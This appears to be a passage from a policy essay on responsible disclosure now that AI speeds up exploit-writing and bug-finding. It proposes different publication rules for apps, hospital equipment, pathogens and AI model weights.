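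AI weakens the software side further by making published information easier to use. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that an open model can turn a published repair into a working attack before users receive the repair. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the Goldilocks zone has widened to include people who could never have built the attack themselves. A repair can now reveal nearly as much as a full description of the fault once did, so publishers gain less by leaving out the details.

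AI can also find faults faster than people can repair them. Suppose a small team maintaining a free program can repair 20 faults a month, and someone with an AI model reports 100 on the same day. When the 90-day deadline arrives, the team has repaired 60, and under the rule the other 40 are published unrepaired. The deadline is meant to hurry slow companies, but in this case it harms a team that is already working as fast as it can.

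A longer deadline is risky because attackers with similar models may find the same faults during the wait. The finder could instead report the most serious faults first, or send each report with a repair written by the model. With repairs supplied, the team would only have to check them. If it could check 40 a month, it would deal with all 100 within the deadline.

The evidence from 2026 does not show whether AI has helped software attackers more than defenders overall. Well-staffed companies seem able to use AI to fix their products sooner. But the old argument for disclosure assumed that faults were slow to find and quick to fix, and for many small teams and hospitals neither is now true.

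### Different rules for different results

A publication policy therefore needs to distinguish between fields, and sometimes between systems within a field. For a phone app, 90 days' notice followed by full details is a good default. For old hospital equipment, it may be better to publish a warning and instructions for disconnecting the machines, but delay the code that demonstrates the attack. For a pathogen with no countermeasure, the hazardous method may have to stay private for years.

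In biology, controlling materials and hands-on training can also be more useful than cutting paragraphs from papers. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar point about nuclear weapons, where control of bomb material remains essential whatever people have read. The exception is a method that removes the last obstacle for skilled people, which an editor could miss by imagining only amateur readers.

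Publishing different parts of an AI project also helps different people. A paper's central idea is most useful to experts who had nearly found it, while working code helps people who could not have written it. Trained weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

The skill a user of those weights still needs depends on the task. A model that can break into a computer network on its own leaves little for its user to do. In biology, the same model can give advice, but someone still has to carry it out in a laboratory. A developer could therefore test one model and reasonably decide that its biological knowledge is safe to release but its hacking ability is not. If a later trial found that beginners with newer models succeeded much more often in the laboratory, the developer would have to reconsider the judgement about biology before releasing the next model.
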